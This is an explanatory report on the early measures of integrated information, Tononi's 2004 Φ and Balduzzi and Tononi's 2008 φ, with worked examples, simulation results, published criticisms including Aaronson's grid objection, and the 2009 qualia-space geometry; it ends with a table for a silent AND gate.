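# Early measures of integrated information: Tononi's Φ of 2004 and Balduzzi and Tononi's φ of 2008

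## Integrated information and Tononi's 2004 measure

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the psychiatrist and neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed at the University of Wisconsin. Its central claim is that consciousness is integrated information, the information a system generates as a whole beyond what its parts generate separately. In the theory, a number called Φ (phi) represents how much consciousness a system has, and one could in principle calculate it for any physical system. The definition of Φ has changed several times. Tononi based the theory on a first version in 2004. In 2008 he and David Balduzzi published a second, which applies to a system in one particular state, and in 2009 they added a geometrical account of the quality of experience. Larger revisions followed in 2014 (IIT 3.0) and 2023 (IIT 4.0). Later authors call the 2004 version IIT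 1.0 and the work of 2008 and 2009 IIT 2.0.

Tononi (2004), in *An information integration theory of consciousness*, separated two problems, and Φ addresses only the first. The first is how much consciousness a system has. For instance, damage to the cerebral cortex and thalamus can abolish experience, while damage to the cerebellum, which has more neurons than the cortex, has little effect on it. The second is what kind of consciousness a system has, such as why colours look the way they do and not the way music sounds.

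### The photodiode and the camera

Tononi starts with a person who watches a blank screen go on and off and reports each time whether it is light or dark. Next to the person is a photodiode, a sensor that detects light, which beeps whenever the screen is on. Both respond correctly, but presumably only the person sees anything. Tononi attributes the difference to the number of alternatives each rules out, not to how complicated the actual scene is. The photodiode has two possible states, so entering one rules out only the other, which amounts to 1 bit of information. The person who sees a lit screen rules out darkness and also every frame of every film that the screen might have shown instead.

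A large number of states is not enough for consciousness, however. The sensor chip of an idealized one-megapixel camera has a million photodiodes and 2^1,000,000 possible states, which corresponds to 1,000,000 bits. It too would enter a different state for every film frame, yet nobody thinks the camera is conscious. Its photodiodes do not interact, so the camera would perform exactly as before if someone cut the chip into a million separate pieces. Cutting up a brain has disastrous effects, and when surgeons sever the main connection between the hemispheres, the result appears to be two subjects of experience, each with a smaller repertoire. Tononi finds the same unity in experience: nobody can see the left half of the visual field independently of the right, or colours independently of shapes.

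So a conscious system must have many possible states and must not be divisible into independent parts. The thought experiments make it plausible that both conditions are necessary. Tononi bases the much stronger claim that they are sufficient on how well the resulting measure accounts for facts about the brain.

### Entropy, mutual information and noise

The standard measure of the size of a repertoire is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p runs over the probabilities of the possible outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a fair die about 2.59 bits. A loaded die has less, because its outcome is less uncertain. The camera chip and an integrated system with equally many states can have the same entropy, so entropy alone cannot be used to distinguish them.

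Mutual information measures what two parts A and B have in common:

MI(A;B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(AB)

Here H(AB) is the joint entropy of A and B. For two independent fair coins, the joint entropy is 2 bits and the mutual information is zero. If one coin always matches the other, the joint entropy is only 1 bit, and the mutual information is 1 bit. But two things can match without either influencing the other. Two photodiodes in front of the same flickering screen share 1 bit, although neither acts on the other.

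Tononi isolates A's influence on B by perturbing the system instead of just observing it. He replaces A's outputs with random noise, so that every pattern is equally likely, and measures how much B's response depends on the noise. Any information B then shares with A must come from A's effect on B.

The measure had two forerunners. In 1994, Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Gerald Edelman introduced neural complexity, which is built on the mutual information between parts of a system and the remainder. Barnett, Buckley and Bullock explain in *A Graph Theoretic Interpretation of Neural Complexity* (2010) that it is low when elements are nearly independent or when they all move together, and peaks somewhere in between. Tononi and Sporns then introduced the injected noise in *Measuring information integration* (2003), the paper that first set out Φ.

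### How the 2004 definition works

Take a subset S of the elements of a system, leave out all external input, and divide S into two parts, A and B. The effective information from A to B is

EI(A→B) = MI(A^Hmax; B)

where A^Hmax means that noise of maximum entropy has replaced the outputs of A. The value is high if the connections are strong and specialized, so that different patterns in A produce different patterns in B. It is low if A hardly affects B, and equally low if A affects B strongly but always in the same way. It can never exceed the maximum entropy of A or of B, whichever is less. The calculation covers every effect that A could have, including effects that would never occur if the system ran undisturbed.

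One then injects noise into B, records the response of A, and adds the two results:

EI(A⇄B) = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A)

If some division of S gives zero, S is two separate things, like two halves of the camera chip. If some division gives a low value, that division is a bottleneck. The amount of information S can integrate therefore depends on its narrowest bottleneck, and finding it requires comparing all the ways of dividing S in two.

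Directly comparing the values for different divisions would be unfair, because smaller parts can exchange less information. A single binary element can send at most 1 bit and receive at most 1 bit, so the division that separates it from the rest has a value of at most 2 bits, even in a system of a billion elements. If Φ were the lowest value, it could not exceed 2 bits in any system of binary elements. Tononi therefore divides each value by the maximum entropy of the smaller part, min{H^max(A), H^max(B)}. The division with the lowest ratio is the minimum information bipartition. Other things being equal, it usually cuts the system in half.

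Φ(S) is the effective information across that bipartition before the division by entropy. The ratio is used only to choose the cut, so another cut can have lower effective information. For example, suppose that cutting four binary elements into halves gives 3 bits, a ratio of 1.5, while cutting off one element gives 2 bits, a ratio of 2. The first cut has the lower ratio, so Φ is 3 bits.

To decide which sets of elements count as single entities, one calculates Φ for every subset, from pairs up to the whole system, and discards any subset that lies inside a larger one with a higher Φ. The remaining subsets with Φ above zero are called complexes, and the one with the highest Φ is the main complex. An element can belong to more than one complex. On Tononi's theory, complexes are the subjects of experience, and an element outside a complex contributes nothing to its experience, even if it sends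 signals to the complex or carries signals from it.

The search is laborious. In *Measuring information integration*, Tononi and Sporns exhaustively searched a system of eight elements, which has 247 subsets of two or more elements and 3,025 bipartitions of those subsets. Each further element roughly triples the number of bipartitions. The result also depends on what counts as an element and how long one waits for a response. A tenth of a millisecond after a disturbance in one half of the brain, the other half has not yet reacted, so Φ is zero, but after about 100 milliseconds it has reacted. Tononi uses the scale in space and time at which Φ is highest. For the brain, he expected this to be tens to hundreds of milliseconds, with cortical minicolumns (small groups of interconnected neurons) as the elements rather than single neurons.

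### Four elements in a ring

The following example, made up for this report, shows the arithmetic for a single time step. Four binary elements form a one-way ring in which element 2 copies element 1, 3 copies 2, 4 copies 3, and 1 copies 4. They can be divided into two groups in seven ways.

| Division | Effective information, both directions | Maximum entropy of smaller part | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
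| {1,2} and {3,4} | 1 + 1 = 2 bits | 2 bits | 1 |
| {1,4} and {2,3} | 1 + 1 = 2 bits | 2 bits | 1 |
| {1,3} and {2,4} | 2 + 2 = 4 bits | 2 bits | 2 |
| Any one element and the other three | 1 + 1 = 2 bits | 1 bit | 2 |

In the first row, noise in {1,2} reaches {3,4} only through element 3, which copies element 2, so it carries 1 bit. Noise in {3,4} reaches {1,2} only through element 1 and also carries 1 bit, which makes 2 bits in total. Cutting off a single element also gives 2 bits, but the ratio is twice as high because one element has half the maximum entropy of a pair. An even split into neighbouring pairs is therefore the weakest link, and Φ = 2 bits. Two or three neighbouring elements taken by themselves reach only 1 bit, so they are excluded in favour of the ring that contains them, and the whole ring is the only complex.

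If the same four elements are wired as two separate pairs, with 1 and 2 copying each other and 3 and 4 copying each other, there are still four connections. None of them links the two pairs, so Φ for the four elements together is zero. Each pair is a separate complex with a Φ of 2 bits.

If one instead removes the connection from 4 to 1, the ring becomes a feedforward system, in which no element's output returns to affect it. Its Φ falls to 1 bit. The 2004 definition adds the two directions together, so effects in one direction are enough to keep Φ above zero. Tononi's own four-element chain, which uses linear elements instead of binary ones, has a Φ of 10 bits.

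### Models of cortex, cerebellum and attention

Tononi supported the theory with computer simulations of small networks. The bit values describe those networks. Nobody obtained them from a brain.

To model the cortex and thalamus, Tononi began with random connection strengths and adjusted them to make Φ as large as possible. The best networks reached 74 bits. In these networks, each element had its own pattern of connections, and every element could reach every other. Φ dropped considerably when he made the connections uniform, and also dropped when he rearranged them into small modules. Tononi took anatomical findings to show that the thalamocortical system has the same combination of specialization and integration as the best networks. The simulation shows what sort of wiring produces high Φ, but the argument for applying this result to the cortex rests on resemblance.

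The cerebellum is a hard case for any theory that ties consciousness to the number of neurons or connections. Patches of its cortex tend to work independently, with little interaction over a distance. Tononi modelled this with three modules of eight strongly interconnected elements each. The network split into three complexes of 20 bits each. Adding more modules of the same kind would only produce more small complexes.

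A third network joined a "visual" group and an "auditory" group to a "supramodal" group, with no direct link between vision and hearing. Together they made one complex with a Φ of 61 bits. When Tononi simulated deep deactivation of the auditory group, that group fell outside the main complex, and Φ dropped only to 57 bits. He offered this as a model of attention, in which the boundary of the complex may shift when someone absorbed in looking stops hearing, while the amount of consciousness hardly changes.

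Tononi used similar models to account for other clinical observations. Input and output pathways attached to a main complex stayed outside it and barely altered its Φ, which would explain why people who lose their retinas as adults still dream in pictures, and why paralysed patients remain conscious. Cutting the "callosal" links between two model hemispheres split one complex into two smaller ones. For dreamless sleep, Tononi used a more detailed model of the visual thalamocortical system, made with Sean Hill. Different disturbances produced different responses in the model's waking mode, but in its sleep mode any disturbance put the whole network into one of the same two states, all firing or all silent, so its repertoire of responses shrank even though the wiring had not changed.

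The exact values of 74, 20, 61 and 57 bits should be treated with some caution. *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* (Balduzzi and Tononi, 2008) describes the earlier work as concerned with stationary Gaussian systems, whose activity is normally distributed with statistics that do not change over time. Entropies in such systems can be calculated from the covariances between elements. Barnett and colleagues report an error in the covariance calculation of the 1994 paper, and *A new measure based on degree distribution that links information theory* (Hadley, McGranaghan and colleagues, 2012) reports that the published code for the 2003 Φ still contained it. Hadley and colleagues did not recalculate the four values. In their own random networks, the 2003 Φ was highest at a medium density of connections, whereas a later measure without the error was highest in very sparse networks.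 The later measure also differs in other ways, so this comparison does not show how much the error contributed to the 2003 Φ's pattern.

### A capacity, whatever the current state

Because noise injection tests everything a system could do, the 2004 Φ is a property of the system and its wiring, and it stays the same whichever state the system is in. The current state determines only which experience occurs. Tononi compared Φ with mass, which one can describe as a disposition to resist acceleration but which has actual effects. A person who woke from a coma for one second would be fully conscious in that second, without having to go through any of the other possible states.

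Tononi drew two predictions from this. A brain in which no neuron fired, but all were ready to respond in differentiated ways, would keep its Φ and would be conscious, "perhaps that nothing was going on". And if electrodes forced every neuron to fire exactly as in a conscious person's brain while the synapses were blocked, the brain would be unconscious, because no element would affect any other.

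Both predictions follow from the definition, and both are very hard to test. In *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data*, Barrett and Seth (2011) point out that measuring this Φ requires disturbing arbitrary parts of a system flexibly, repeatedly and reversibly, which is infeasible outside simulation except in trivial cases. They also doubt that capacity is the right notion, citing William James's view of consciousness as a process.

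### The criticism of 2006

*Theories and measures of consciousness* (2006), by Anil Seth, Eugene Izhikevich, George Reeke and Gerald Edelman, was the most detailed early examination of Φ. Edelman was also Tononi's co-author on neural complexity. The paper analysed the strengths and limits of Φ and two other measures of complexity.

Their main counterexample is a network of n elements, each connected to all the others and to itself. Element j sends out +2^j if its state is positive and −2^j if it is negative, and every element takes the sum of these signals as its next state. All elements therefore receive the same input. Element n's signal outweighs all the others combined and determines the sign of the sum, so within two steps the network settles into one of two uniform states and stays there. Despite this very simple behavior, the network's Φ is n bits.

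The powers of two produce this result. With three elements, the signals are ±2, ±4 and ±8, and their eight combinations give eight different sums, from −14 to 14, so each sum reveals the sign of every signal. Noise in k elements therefore yields k bits in any elements that receive it, and for any division of the network the bits in the two directions add up to n. A thousand such elements would have a Φ of 1,000 bits.

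Seth and his co-authors then described the same network by recording only the sign of the sum rather than its full value, since the sign is all that an element ever passes on. The network behaves identically, but each element now has only two possible states. Because of this, and because all the elements receive the same input, at most 1 bit can pass in either direction across any division of the network, so Φ is at most 2 bits for any n. The amount of consciousness that the theory assigns to the network therefore depends on which variables an observer uses to describe it. Tononi's rule of choosing the scale with the highest Φ helps little, because it favours the description that makes a trivial network highly conscious.

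Φ has a worse problem with continuous variables. Two oscillators that lock into step share the exact value of their phase, and an exact real number has infinite entropy, so this two-element system has an infinite Φ. Differential entropy is a finite substitute, but its value changes with the units of measurement. It can also be zero or negative, in which case the division that selects the weakest link no longer makes sense. The critics also found a gap in the timing. If one reads the state of B at the same instant that noise replaces the state of A, the noise has had no time to affect B, and Φ is zero for every system that runs in discrete steps. The ring calculation avoids this by reading B one step later.

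The critics acknowledged that neural complexity and causal density, the measure they preferred, also vary with the choice of variables. But nobody had proposed either as the quantity of subjective experience, and a measure proposed as that has to meet a higher standard. Reeke objected to treating any single measure as the quantity of subjective experience. In Rockefeller University's *Measuring awareness is not as simple as a single number*, he compared it to "measuring the economy using only the gross domestic product".

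Balduzzi and Tononi do not cite the 2006 paper in their main text, but one passage comes closest to a reply. They concede that arbitrarily high values seem trivial to produce. If one unit has 2^n possible outputs and a second unit copies it, the pair integrates n bits. But such units would have to be built. If each consists of n binary elements, and each element in the second unit copies its counterpart in the first, the system is really n unconnected couples that integrate 1 bit each, and the whole integrates nothing. They conclude that one must analyse every system down to its elementary components.

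Balduzzi and Tononi made this argument to defend the 2008 measure, but it also applies to the network with the powers of two, whose elements need a huge range of internal states and would have to contain parts of their own. This gives a reason to distrust the figure of n bits. The argument also depends heavily on the notion of an elementary component, and Balduzzi and Tononi left it to future work to determine when an element counts as indivisible. In 2004 Tononi had expected whole minicolumns to give the brain a higher Φ than single neurons would, and a minicolumn is plainly not an elementary component.

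## The 2008 measure of information generated by a state

The models behind the 2004 measure have fixed statistics, so they cannot represent a system that changes state. In 2008, Balduzzi and Tononi rebuilt the measure for systems that change in discrete time steps. Each element has a small number of possible outputs, usually 0 (silent) and 1 (firing). A rule, which may be probabilistic, sets the element's next output based only on its current inputs. The new measure, φ, applies to a single transition and is the information that a system generates as a whole by entering its current state.

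### Effective information and three AND gates

The definition relies on relative entropy, or Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution p departs from another, q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

The relative entropy D(p‖q) is zero if the distributions p and q are identical and positive otherwise. If q assigns equal probability to eight outcomes and p assigns probability 1 to one of them, D(p‖q) is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Swapping p and q usually changes the result, so relative entropy is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

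Effective information, which in 2004 meant the effect of one part on another, now compares two distributions over the states the system could have been in one step earlier. The a priori repertoire gives all of them the same probability, as if nobody knew the system's rules or its current state. The a posteriori repertoire takes both into account. To find it, one puts the system into every possible state in turn and records how often the current state x₁ follows. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an earlier state x₀ is then

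p(x₀ | x₁) = p(x₁ | x₀) / Σ p(x₁ | x₀′)

where the sum runs over all possible earlier states x₀′. Effective information is the entropy of the a posteriori repertoire relative to the a priori one. For n binary elements, this equals n bits minus the ordinary entropy of the a posteriori repertoire.

Balduzzi and Tononi's first example has three AND gates, each of which fires only if the other two have just fired. If the system is now in state 001, with only the third gate firing, the first two gates must have been firing and the third silent, so the earlier state must have been 110. This rules out seven of the eight possible earlier states and generates 3 bits of effective information. If the system is in state 000 instead, the earlier state could have been 000, 100, 010 or 001, since no gate fires unless at least two were active before. Four equally likely earlier states have an entropy of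 2 bits, which leaves 1 bit of effective information.

A system whose elements always fire generates no information, because every earlier state leads to the same result. A system whose elements fire at random also generates none. The calculation treats signals from outside the system as noise and averages over them, because it measures only the information generated by interactions inside the system.

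### Comparing the whole with its parts

Effective information does not show whether a system is integrated. For example, a system might consist of two separate pairs of elements, with the members of each pair copying each other. Each state of the four elements has only one possible cause among the 16 previous states, so the effective information is 4 bits. But each pair generates 2 of those bits by itself, so the whole system generates no information beyond what the pairs generate separately.

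To subtract what the parts do alone, Balduzzi and Tononi treat each part as a system of its own, with signals from the other parts replaced by noise. Each part then has its own a posteriori repertoire. Multiplying these together gives the distribution over earlier states that the parts specify independently, and φ is the entropy of the whole system's repertoire relative to this product:

φ(x₁) = D( p(X₀→x₁) ‖ Π p(Mᵏ₀→μᵏ₁) )

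Here p(X₀→x₁) is the a posteriori repertoire of the whole, Mᵏ is the k-th part and μᵏ₁ is that part's current state. For the two pairs, the distributions are identical and φ is zero. Epasto and Nardelli (2010), in *On a model for integrated information*, proved that φ is zero for every system made of independent components. Their formula subtracts the effective information of the parts from that of the whole. It agrees with the 2008 formula when averaged over all states, but can differ from it for a single state.

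As in 2004, the result depends on where one divides the system, and φ is the value at its weakest link. The search now covers divisions into any number of parts. Small parts still make the value artificially low, and a large number of parts tends to make it high, so before comparing divisions one divides each value by

N = (m − 1) × min Hᵐᵃˣ(Mᵏ)

where m is the number of parts and the minimum is the maximum entropy of the smallest part. The division with the lowest ratio is the minimum information partition, and φ is the value there before normalization. If several divisions tie, the one with the lowest value before normalization wins.

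The search also includes the "total partition", which leaves the system undivided. Comparing a system with itself would always give zero, so Balduzzi and Tononi define the value for this partition as the effective information of the whole system divided by its maximum entropy. When the total partition has the lowest ratio, all the effective information counts as integrated.

The one-way ring of four copying elements, which had a Φ of 2 bits under the 2004 measure, illustrates the calculation. Every state has one cause, so the total partition has a value of 4 bits and a ratio of 4/4 = 1. When the ring is cut into two neighbouring pairs, the state of each pair determines the earlier state of only one of its two elements. The state of the whole ring determines the earlier states of all four, so this cut has a value of 2 bits and a ratio of 2/2 = 1. No other division has a lower ratio. The rule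 for ties selects the cut into pairs, so φ is also 2 bits.

The rule for complexes stayed the same. In one example, three extra elements copy the outputs of the three AND gates. The gates form a complex with a φ of 3 bits, but φ for all six elements is zero, because the copies rule out nothing beyond what the gates already rule out. Balduzzi and Tononi compare the copying elements to the photodiodes of a camera taking a snapshot.

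### Consciousness that varies with the state

In the ring, φ is the same in every state because a copied 0 gives as much information as a copied 1. In most systems, however, φ changes from one state to the next, and so does the amount of consciousness the theory assigns. Under the 2004 measure, that amount depended only on the wiring.

Balduzzi and Tononi computed φ for networks of a dozen or fewer elements, mostly considering only divisions into two parts to save computing time. In four of the networks, where an element fires if it receives at least two signals, φ was low when no element was firing, highest at intermediate levels of activity, and zero when every element was firing. A silent element rules out little, since many input patterns would have left it silent. When all the elements fire, the parts taken separately narrow down the possible causes as far as the whole network does.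 At intermediate levels, the whole network narrows them down much further than the parts do. Balduzzi and Tononi suggest that the same pattern could explain why people lose consciousness both in deep anaesthesia, when cortical activity is very low, and in generalized seizures, when neurons fire intensely and in synchrony.

Balduzzi and Tononi then changed the rules of an eight-element network so that it alternated between almost no activity and almost total activity. Over 120 time steps, φ rose briefly whenever a few elements were active and fell almost to zero at both extremes. Neurons in the cortex alternate in a loosely similar way about once a second during deep sleep.

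Some evidence from real brains comes from experiments in which researchers stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse through the skull and record the electrical response by electroencephalography (EEG). Tononi and Koch (2015) report that in conscious people the pulse sets off a complex pattern that spreads widely and varies across place and time. In deep sleep and under several anaesthetics, the response either stays local or spreads in a stereotyped form. The perturbational complexity index, which measures how hard the response is to compress, was lower in every condition of lost consciousness they list and high in every conscious subject tested by then, including brain-damaged patients. These results fit the idea that consciousness needs both integration and differentiation, but the experiments do not compute φ. The index summarizes scalp voltages after one kind of disturbance, while φ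 requires the probability of every transition between states of the system's elements. A high index therefore supports the general idea much more than it supports the 2008 formula.

The change also weakened the 2004 prediction that a silent but responsive brain would keep its full Φ. The silent networks in the 2008 paper have only a little φ, which they get because staying silent rules out some causes. Tononi and Koch kept a qualified form of the prediction: a cortex may generate experience when most of its pyramidal neurons are nearly silent. If a drug prevented the same neurons from firing, they would contribute nothing.

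Balduzzi and Tononi calculated φ for Hopfield networks, which store patterns called attractors and settle into one of them from almost any starting point. In an eight-element network with six attractors, the attractors had the lowest φ of all 256 states, because each part alone specified nearly the same cause as the whole. φ was high in "tense" states, in which every pair of elements was in its usual relation but the overall pattern conflicted with the wiring. Noise lowered φ and could break the complex into separate pairs. Balduzzi and Tononi also used a genetic algorithm to find a similar network that would not settle. Over 800 steps, its φ ranged from 0.25 to 2.9 bits and exceeded 1.1 bits 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.3 bits for an ordinary Hopfield network near an attractor.

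### The same behaviour from different wiring

φ also depends on how a system produces its states. Balduzzi and Tononi built a four-element system that counts in binary from 0000 to 1111 and starts again. When the elements interact to work out the next number, φ is 4 bits in some states and 0.19 bits in others. They then replaced the elements with four that ignore one another and each play back a fixed list of outputs. The sequence is identical, but φ is zero throughout. Strictly, the replaying elements fall outside the 2008 framework, since they need memory, and the last one has to remember eight steps. The zero follows in any case from the lack of interaction. Nobody could tell the two systems apart by watching them, only by disturbing them.

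A system that ran through the same 16 states in a scrambled order had a φ of 4 bits in every state. It needed denser wiring and more complicated rules than the counter. Balduzzi and Tononi take this as a sign that φ tracks the complexity of the interactions behind a behaviour.

Their comparison of different kinds of wiring gave these values:

| Network | φ |
|---|---|
| Eight AND gates, wiring optimized for one state | 3.75 bits |
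| 3×3 grid of AND gates | at most 2.3 bits |
| Feedforward tree | 0.3 bits when silent, 1 bit when all elements fire |
| Parity network of any size (elements fire on an odd number of signals) | 1 bit |
| Four-element majority network | 0.79 bits |
| Four-element modules with sparse links between them | 0.7 bits for the whole, 1.2 bits for each module |

The parity and majority networks are homogeneous, meaning that every element follows the same rule and receives the same signals from all elements, including itself. In a homogeneous network of binary elements, φ averages at most 1 bit, however many elements there are. The main counterexample in the 2006 criticism was a homogeneous network with a Φ of n bits. If its elements are binary, the 2008 measure assigns it almost no integrated information.

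In the feedforward tree, the connection to the single top element is the bottleneck. Adding a second top element that responds to the same patterns as the first reduces φ to zero, while adding one that responds to different patterns raises φ from 0.3 to 0.5 bits. In feedforward networks without such a bottleneck, φ grows with network size. Under the 2008 theory, feedforward wiring was therefore inefficient but still had some consciousness, whereas under IIT 3.0 it has none.

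### Aaronson's objection and the conscious grid

Grids have no upper limit on φ either. In a square grid of n×n XOR gates connected to their neighbours, the weakest link is across a straight cut through the middle. Only the gates along the cut interact across it, so φ is n bits, whatever state the grid is in. A 1,000×1,000 grid has a million gates and a φ of 1,000 bits. Balduzzi and Tononi presented this as a sign of how inefficient grids are. But a grid can be any size, so if consciousness is integrated information, a large enough grid should be more conscious than a person.

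The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made this kind of consequence his main objection to the theory in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014). His Φ is close to the 2004 measure, except that the receiving part starts from its current state while noise replaces the other part. He did not use the 2008 φ.

Aaronson's system has n variables, each with a value from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime number well above n. At each step, it multiplies the list of values by a Vandermonde matrix, which amounts to evaluating a polynomial at n points, an operation also used in the Reed-Solomon codes that correct errors on CDs and DVDs. With this matrix, every set of outputs depends on every set of inputs as strongly as possible. All cuts therefore have the same normalized value, but their values before normalization range from 2 log₂ p to n log₂ p bits, and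 Aaronson found no rule for choosing among them. He avoided this problem by using only the first half of the matrix's rows, each twice. An even split then has a lower normalized value than any other cut, and Φ is (n/2) log₂ p bits. With n around 10¹⁴, Φ would exceed any plausible value for a human brain, even though the system only performs a fixed calculation.

Balduzzi and Tononi had given a rule for ties in 2008, under which the original matrix would have an Aaronson Φ of only 2 log₂ p bits. This does not help the theory, because the 2008 φ of the same system is much higher. The matrix is invertible, so every state has exactly one cause and the total partition has a ratio of 1. Every actual division has a higher ratio, because noise from the other parts removes most or all of the information about a part's own past. φ is therefore n log₂ p bits, the maximum possible.

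One could object, as Balduzzi and Tononi did about units with many internal states, that the variables are not elementary components and that φ might be much lower in a circuit of real logic gates. Aaronson anticipated this objection. Low-density parity-check codes and expander graphs, which are sparse but very well connected networks, spread information almost as thoroughly using simple gates with only a few connections each. He did not calculate Φ for such a circuit but was confident that someone could build one with a very high value. In his slides for *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness* (2019), Aaronson called the XOR grid an "even simpler counterexample".

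Tononi brought the grid into the debate in a 14-page essay answering Aaronson's 2014 post. Aaronson quotes the essay at length in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi noted that Aaronson had not used the latest version of the theory, but he accepted the conclusion that a large enough network of XOR gates is conscious, even if it is only a plain two-dimensional grid. He argued that science often overturns common sense, so a theory should be tested against established facts, such as the loss of consciousness in dreamless sleep and the cerebellum's small role in consciousness. To make the conclusion seem less strange, he gave the example of a person looking at a blank wall, who experiences a great many locations, all with definite distances and directions from one another. In his view, something physical must specify those relations, and a grid has the right causal structure to do it.

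Aaronson replied that people can only recognize a definition of consciousness as correct if it agrees with the clearest cases. He compared a definition that fails this test to a broken thermometer that shows boiling water as colder than ice. He also objected to Tononi's use of the cerebellum. Patients who lose it remain conscious, but that shows only that it contributes little to their consciousness. The cerebellum might still have a separate consciousness of its own. Tononi dismisses this possibility as implausible but does not let others dismiss a conscious grid on the same grounds. As for the wall, a rope also looks like an ordered series of points, yet Φ for a single line of gates stays tiny however long the line is.

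The point about the cerebellum is hard to answer. Tononi could say that evidence from human brains supports the theory and that applying it to the grid is an extrapolation, which is how Tononi and Koch describe their general method. But evidence from brains alone would fit equally well if high φ were necessary for consciousness without being sufficient, and Aaronson allows that it may be necessary.

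### Too many partitions and too many measures

The other main difficulty is calculating φ for large systems. Eight elements can be divided in 4,140 ways, counting the total partition, and twenty elements in more than 50 trillion. Each added binary element also doubles the number of states. Balduzzi and Tononi accepted that nobody could calculate φ for parts of a human brain, even with a complete wiring diagram. Aaronson conjectured that even approximating Φ is NP-hard, which would make an efficient general method unlikely.

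The normalization also creates a conceptual problem, because it selects a cut using one quantity while φ measures another. Aaronson secured a large, well-defined Φ by repeating rows of his matrix, a change that made the system less integrated and that a measure of integration should not reward.

Other researchers have proposed replacements, most of which use a system's ordinary activity and can work with recorded data. Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, compared six:

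| Measure | What it measures | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-sum Φ | Information about the past lost when one splits the system | Can be negative |
| Stochastic interaction | Uncertainty about the past gained by splitting it | Changes when one rescales the variables |
| Integrated synergy | Information that only the parts together provide | No agreed definition of redundancy |
| Decoder-based Φ* | Loss of accuracy in decoding the past when one ignores links between parts | Exact method known only for some kinds of system |
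| Geometric Φ | Distance to the nearest model without links between parts | Very hard to calculate |
| Causal density | Average flow of information between parts | Does not compare the whole with its parts |

Two later measures derive directly from the 2008 φ. Averaged over all states, φ can be written as a difference in information or as a difference in uncertainty. The two formulas are equal if all earlier states are equally likely. In a system's ordinary activity, earlier states usually aren't equally likely, and the formulas give different values.

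Mediano and colleagues calculated all six measures on simulated networks of eight noisy, linearly interacting nodes, varying the wiring, connection strength and noise correlation. They used only even splits and no normalization, so that the choice of partition would not affect the comparison. They found that "no two measures show consistent agreement across all analyses", and only some of the six reflected a balance between integration and independence. Tegmark's *Improved Measures of Integrated Information* (2016) classified the possible definitions by how they separate the parts (five ways), which distributions they compare (twelve choices) and how they compare them (seven ways). Only a handful of the 420 combinations met his basic requirements.

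Measures based on ordinary activity alone also cannot distinguish the binary counter from its replay, because both produce the same sequence of states. Balduzzi and Tononi considered this distinction essential.

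## Qualia space and the quality of experience

Someone who sees pure red and someone who hears a piercing sound may be equally conscious, in which case Φ is the same for both. Why the two experiences differ in quality is the second of the two problems that Tononi separated in 2004. He proposed that the quality of an experience depends on how the elements of a complex inform one another. The mathematics for describing this changed as much as the measure of the quantity of consciousness did.

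### A matrix of effective information

In 2004, Tononi described the quality of experience with a matrix that lists the effective information from each subset of a complex to every other subset. He compared two systems of four linear elements. In the divergent system, element 1 sends equally strong connections to the other three. In the chain, element 1 connects to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 4. Each system is a single complex with a Φ of 10 bits, but their matrices differ. Only element 1 of the divergent system has outgoing connections, so for any division of that system into two parts, the effective information in one direction is zero. The chain's matrix has far fewer zeros. Its entry from {1,3} to {2,4} is twice as high as its other non-zero entries, because two of the chain's three connections run in that direction.

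In this version, qualia space has one dimension for each element. In a simplified picture, each element is an axis, the matrix sets the angles between the axes, and the elements' current activity determines a point. The same activity pattern is therefore a different experience in the chain and in the divergent system. Red is not a smaller amount of blue, so the two may be separate axes, and Tononi expected the effective information between them to be higher than between either colour and the sound of a trumpet. He also thought an engineer could design the quality of an artificial system's experience by structuring its matrix. But he conceded that the matrix does not show the space's organization compactly, and that standard methods for extracting that organization would have trouble because the entries are asymmetrical and involve whole groups of elements.

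### One axis for every state

The 2008 paper covered only the amount of integrated information, and in its closing discussion Balduzzi and Tononi left the geometry of qualia space to future work. They published that work in *Qualia* (Balduzzi and Tononi, 2009), which gives the space one axis for each possible state of the complex, or 2ⁿ axes for n binary elements. A repertoire assigns a probability to each state, so it is a point in the space with those probabilities as its coordinates.

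The shape for a complex in its current state has a point for each subset of the complex's connections. That point is the a posteriori repertoire, computed as in 2008, with only those connections engaged and the rest replaced with noise. The bottom of the shape is the a priori repertoire, where no connections are engaged, and the top is the point for all the connections together. Arrows run from the point for each subset to the points for the larger subsets that contain it. The length of an arrow is the relative entropy between its two repertoires, which measures how much information the added connections generate given those already engaged. Its direction shows which earlier states the added connections make more or less likely. The points and arrows together form the quale, and Balduzzi and Tononi claim that its shape completely determines what the experience is like.

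The point in this space for the minimum information partition includes all connections within the parts and none between them. The arrow from this point to the top has length Φ, the 2009 paper's symbol for the φ of 2008, so Balduzzi and Tononi call Φ the height of the quale. For two pairs with no connections between them, Φ is zero, so the partition's point coincides with the top and the quale is flat.

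Even tiny systems have complicated qualia. One of the paper's examples has nine connections and four elements, each of which fires if it receives at least two signals. Its qualia space has 16 axes. The connections have 512 subsets, which specify 399 different points when only element 1 is firing. If element 3 starts firing too, Φ stays at 2 bits but almost every repertoire changes, so the quality of a system's experience can change while the quantity stays the same. In 2004, the wiring fixed the structure of the space and each state was a point in it, whereas in 2009 each state has its own shape.

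### A silent AND gate

Suppose an AND gate with two inputs is silent. Its own earlier state makes no difference, so only the four possible earlier states of the inputs matter. When only the first connection is engaged, the second input is noise. The gate is then always silent if the first input was silent, and silent half the time if the first input fired. So if the gate is silent, the probability that the first input was silent is 2/3.

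| Earlier inputs | No connections | First only | Second only | Both | Product of the two single results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 4/9 |
| 01 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| 10 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| 11 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/9 |

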